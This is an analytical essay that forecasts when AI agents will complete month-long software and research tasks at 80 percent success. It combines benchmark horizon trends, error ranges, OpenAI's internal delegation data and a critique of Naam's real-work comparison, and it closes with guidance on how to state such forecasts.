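For the 80 percent date, the doubling time matters most, followed by the starting horizon and the ratio. At 95 percent, the ratio matters more than the starting horizon, because a flatter success curve delays the date more at higher thresholds. At 50 percent, the ratio has no effect, and the doubling time and starting horizon matter about equally.

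This order depends on how far off each input could plausibly be. Doubling times are much better measured than horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changes by at most 10 percent, which moves the 80 percent date by only 1.6 months, while the factor of 2.3 for horizons moves it by 4.3 months. The doubling time still comes first in the table because growth may speed up or slow down, and better measurement of today's models wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

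A simple way to combine the three shifts is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, the usual rule for independent errors. On the late side, 12.4, 4.8 and 3.6 months combine to 13.8. On the early side, 7.5, 4.8 and 1.2 months (the last for a ratio of 4) combine to 9.0. The 80 percent date of March 2028 then ranges from June 2027 to May 2029. The errors aren't fully independent, since a tilted success curve distorts both the horizon and the ratio, but the doubling time accounts for most of the range anyway.

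### OpenAI's data on its own research

These dates are for benchmark tasks. To find out how well they carry over to real work, we need success rates on jobs that people wanted done, sorted by how long a person would take. OpenAI has published some of these rates.

In OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judges whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure. OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain.

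Both the outcomes and the human times are therefore less certain than METR's. METR's outcomes come mostly from scoring programs, and its human times in the older suites come mostly from timed attempts. Over the previous six months, more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. METR's agents get no such help, so only OpenAI's unassisted successes are comparable.

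A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a delegated task without anyone stepping in:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates allow a rough estimate of two horizons. The geometric middles of the two bands, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, are one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one, a drop of 0.46 per doubling of task length. Extending that line to log-odds of 0 and 1.39 gives the horizons at 50 and 80 percent success.

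| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| Ratio | 4.0 | 8.1 | |

On this reading, the 50 percent horizon grew almost as fast as METR's trend while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed, so the ratio between them doubled in seven months. If the same were happening on METR's suite, the delay between 50 percent dates and 80 percent dates would be growing.

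The 80 percent horizons are uncertain because they lie more than three doublings below the middle of the shorter band, where a small error in either success rate changes them a lot. OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed over the period, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. If researchers learned which long jobs suit an agent, success would rise fastest in the longer band, and the curve would flatten even if the agents had not changed.

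The success rates are a more reliable guide than the horizons. The log-odds of success rose by 0.15 a month in the shorter band and 0.18 in the longer band. The rate expected from METR's trend, with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, is 0.17. At the measured rates, success on tasks of two to eight hours takes about eight to nine months to rise from 50 to 80 percent, close to the 8.4 months calculated from the benchmark. So at the lengths OpenAI measured, success on real work is much lower than on METR's tasks but has been improving at about the same pace.

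If the internal 50 percent horizon kept doubling every five months, it would grow from 2 hours 13 minutes to 167 hours in about 31 months. OpenAI's agents would have a 50 percent success rate on one-month research tasks in May 2029, 22 months after the benchmark date. This projection goes almost five doublings past the middle of the longest band in the data. If the curve kept flattening, success on month-long tasks would come sooner, and high reliability on short tasks would come later.

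Success rates also differ widely between jobs, which averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If the tasks were about equally long, that difference would equal more than 14 months of progress at 0.17 log-odds a month. For a software project, the 25 percent success rate on coding tasks may be the better guide.

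Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

### Naam's comparison in months

Naam's factors of 33 and 41 are based on very short internal horizons. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80 percent horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure matches the rough calculation from the company's October success rates.

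Naam compared these horizons with benchmark-based estimates for the same models, the original *AI 2027* scenario, and an estimate for the best models on 1 September 2026. The table shows how many times longer each benchmark or scenario horizon is, and the last column converts that factor to calendar time at 3.6 months per doubling.

| Comparison, at 80% success | OpenAI | Google | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
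| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 | 18 to 19 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 | 24 to 25 |
| Best models on 1 September | 133 | 177 | 25 to 27 |

The first row is the most useful because the other two also include differences between models or errors in the scenario. Adding 18 to 19 months to March 2028 gives September or October 2029 as the date for 80 percent success on a real one-month research project.

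The conversion assumes that horizons on real work double as fast as those on the benchmark. Naam argues that they double more slowly and that the gap is growing. With the 19-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's 80 percent horizons, a 33-fold increase would take nearly eight years. That estimate relies on the least reliable part of OpenAI's data, and the steady rise in success on tasks of two to eight hours counts against it. Still, it shows that the wait could be longer than 18 months.

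### Objections to the comparison

To get the benchmark figures, Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of general capability, to horizons on METR's scale. A general score can overstate or understate a model's software ability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but software scores of 164 for GPT-6 Astra and 167 for Fable 5.1. Converting the overall score would make GPT-6 Astra look better at software than it is.

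This makes little difference to the first row of the table. A factor of 33 over 16 minutes is just under nine hours, and dividing GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon by 5 to 10 gives four to eight hours. If OpenAI's October data come mainly from models of that level, the gap is still a factor of 15 to 30. The estimate for the best models on 1 September, 26.7 hours at 80 percent, is more doubtful. At a ratio of 5, it implies a 50 percent horizon of 133 hours, more than three times what METR's update suggests for recent models nearly three months later.

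A second objection is that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a bad idea work or find a bug that isn't there, and a person would fail too. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks in each band were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 57.5 and 43.8 percent. The same calculation would then give a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes. The factor of 33 would shrink to 12, which still corresponds to 13 months.

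Impossible tasks, like faulty ones in METR's suite, distort horizons more at higher thresholds, so the 50 percent horizons are better for comparing internal data with a benchmark. Those horizons are 40 hours and 2 hours 13 minutes, which differ by a factor of 18, or 15 months at the benchmark's doubling time.

Another lab may also be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic is the obvious candidate because Fable 5.1 leads on software, where METR found faster progress. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. But The Rundown AI points out that leading means completing most of a task under human supervision, not finishing a delegated task alone.

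The objection can't be settled directly, because Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. But to account for the whole gap, Anthropic's agents would have to be about five doublings, or a year and a half, ahead on real work, and the companies' ECI scores are close. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI. None of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

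The objections probably reduce Naam's gap without closing it. For research work inside an AI company, it is reasonable to add 12 to 18 months to the benchmark date, with more room for error on the late side. Naam's title, which calls the charts wrong, goes too far as a criticism of METR, because METR itself reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. The criticism does apply to forecasters who use a date for benchmark tasks as a date for research.

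### How to report the date

A forecast that AI will be able to do month-long projects by 2028 should state the success-rate threshold, the starting horizon and the doubling time. Readers need these to check the claim, and the last two also let them update the date when METR publishes new figures. For any threshold above 50 percent, the forecast should also give the ratio between the 50 percent horizon and the horizon at that threshold, or the slope used to calculate it.

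The type of task needs the most care. At 50 percent success, the date for a one-month project could be anywhere from 2026 to 2029 depending on the kind of work:

- For software with an extremely precise specification, the date has probably passed. In March 2026 Cotra judged that agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on such work, citing a browser, a C compiler and the port of a large game, all done imperfectly.
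- For tasks like METR's, the date is July 2027.
- For the research tasks that OpenAI's staff delegate, it is around May 2029, if the internal horizon keeps growing at its recent rate.

If the scenario step falls between two of these types, it is better to give a date for each than to widen the range around one of them. For the project as described here, a complete statement would be:

> In about March 2028, with a range of June 2027 to May 2029, an AI agent will have an 80 percent chance of completing a self-contained, automatically checkable software project that would take a skilled newcomer one working month (167 hours). This forecast assumes that the 50 percent horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, and that the 80 percent horizon is one fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon.
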